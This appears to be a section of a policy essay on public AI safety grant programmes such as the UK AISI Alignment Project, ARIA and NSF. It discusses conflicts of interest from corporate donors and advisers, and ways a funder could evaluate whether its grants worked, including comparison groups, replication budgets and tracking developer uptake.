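A company that pays for safety research has an interest in what researchers study and find. It might prefer work that makes its models easier to sell over work that suggests not releasing them. Even if the company never interferes, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid embarrassing it. AISI also has a conflict of interest, because it tests the models of companies that help fund its grant programme.

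OpenAI said its contribution would increase the number of projects without influencing which ones AISI chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing partly supports this, because AISI had published its agenda and closed applications months before it announced OpenAI's support. However, Anthropic and Amazon had backed the fund from the start.

The written rules are weaker than OpenAI's promise. UK AISI's guidance lets each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria. Funders other than the British government may also attach their own terms to a grant, and the guidance doesn't specify whether those terms could restrict publication. These rules make it possible for a company to influence a decision, though they don't show that any company has done so.

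Conflicts of interest can come from advisers as well as from company money. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, the non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. LawZero may have deserved the money, and advisers in a small field will often have links to applicants. AISI should still disclose whether Bengio stayed out of the decision, since neither its announcement nor the government's includes this information.

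NSF had a stricter rule for its private partners, which barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. This prevented the donors' staff from benefiting from the fund, but it didn't stop the donors from influencing its topics.

Companies can influence which topics are researched even when they don't fund the work. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) says the programme's research challenges drew partly on a workshop with eight leading AI companies. Consulting them makes sense, because they know which problems arise in the newest models. People who study the harm those companies cause are likely to suggest different problems, so a funder should ask them too.

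Conflicts of interest can also affect the people who run a public funder. In September 2026, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior job at Anthropic, which had ARIA as a customer, and planned to keep both roles. A government department had reviewed the arrangement and approved safeguards, including a requirement that Clifford step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Nobody accused him of doing anything improper, but he announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic, under pressure from senior members of parliament, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

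Stepping aside from particular decisions can work for one member of a large panel, but it is less convincing for a chair, who can influence an agency's direction without attending every vote. The case also shows that one department's approval may not be enough to keep public confidence.

Governments could deal with most of these problems and still accept company money. They could put it in a common pool, bar donors from scoring proposals, publish each donor's contribution and terms, and guarantee that researchers can publish what they find. A company that wants independent research would have little reason to object. The same questions will soon apply to private funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projects that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will increase its AI safety grants from zero in 2025 to about $250 million in 2026.

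### How could a funder tell whether its grants worked?

None of the announcements and programme pages described above includes an evaluation of what the grants achieved. It is too soon to expect one for the Alignment Project. AISI set a default project length of one year and allowed up to two, so a typical project that began when the grants became public would end in February 2027. The closest thing to a public evaluation is ARIA's explanation of why it changed Safeguarded AI, but that is more about the programme's assumptions than its research.

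AISI will at least know whether grantees do what they promised, because it normally pays them monthly, after they report on agreed milestones, and reviews a final report from each project. Schmidt Sciences, a funder of the joint call on AI agents, usually pays for one year at a time and may stop if progress is poor. Both methods limit waste, but payment in arrears can cause trouble for small organisations without savings, and yearly funding can do the same for universities that must have several years' money before they hire anyone. AISI makes occasional exceptions to payment in arrears, and Schmidt Sciences can pay in advance where a university's rules require it.

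A milestone that requires a grantee to show that a technique works by month nine can still make an honest negative result look like failure. A better milestone would be to complete a fair test, using a method agreed beforehand, with the grantee paid whatever the result. AISI's final reports also go to the team that runs the fund, which has an interest in finding that its grants succeeded. An outside group could review a random sample of the reports at little cost.

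Reports from funded applicants can't show what would have happened without the money. To estimate that, AISI could follow the 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded. They passed the same first stage and also had a sponsor's help, so they are a much better comparison than researchers in general. The fairest comparison would be between projects just above and just below the cutoff, because those were probably about equally good.

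The sample is small, though. Suppose 50% of funded projects produce a finding that another team later confirms, compared with 30% of similar projects that AISI rejected. Comparing all 60 winners with all 41 near misses would detect that difference only about half the time. Comparing the 20 projects on each side of the cutoff would be fairer but would detect it at most a quarter of the time. The New Zealand study of winners and losers in a funding lottery had the same problem, with 88 researchers.

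Some applicants who narrowly miss a grant will get money elsewhere, especially now that private funders are growing fast. If these applicants do as well as the winners, the grants may have been useless, or another funder may have funded them instead. To tell which, AISI would need to ask each applicant what happened after the decision. Several funders could combine their data for a larger sample, provided they agreed on what to record before they knew the results.

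AISI could learn other useful things without a comparison group. One aim of the Alignment Project was to bring in people from other fields, so AISI could count how many grant winners were new to AI safety and how many of those still work on it two years after their grants end. If most have left by then, the fund will have paid for some papers without building a lasting group of researchers.

A replication budget would test whether the findings are true. If AISI reserved 5% of £27 million, it would have £1.35 million, enough for 27 replications at £50,000 each. It could limit them to the results that developers or regulators most want to use. The current rules make replication hard to fund because they require applicants to go beyond incremental improvements to existing work. A separate budget would avoid that requirement. ARIA's attacking team does something similar during the project, so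 grantees can still fix what it finds.

Funders also need to know whether developers use the results. Irving writes that no developer used control measures when AISI began its research on AI control, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind. These deployments are evidence that the approach was practical, but they don't show how much AISI contributed, because others were also working on control and the companies had their own reasons to monitor their models.

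Several large developers belong to the Alignment Project's coalition, so AISI could ask them each year which funded techniques they have tried, which they have kept and why they dropped the rest. A company could answer in confidence if the details would help an attacker. Their answers would also give the public more in return for letting companies join the fund.

Uptake is a bad test for some grants. Silverstein and Ganguli's work on training may take years to affect a product, and a proof that a popular safeguard can't work might be valuable because it leads developers to drop the safeguard. For projects like these, AISI could ask independent specialists after two or three years whether the research had changed what they believed or chose to work on.
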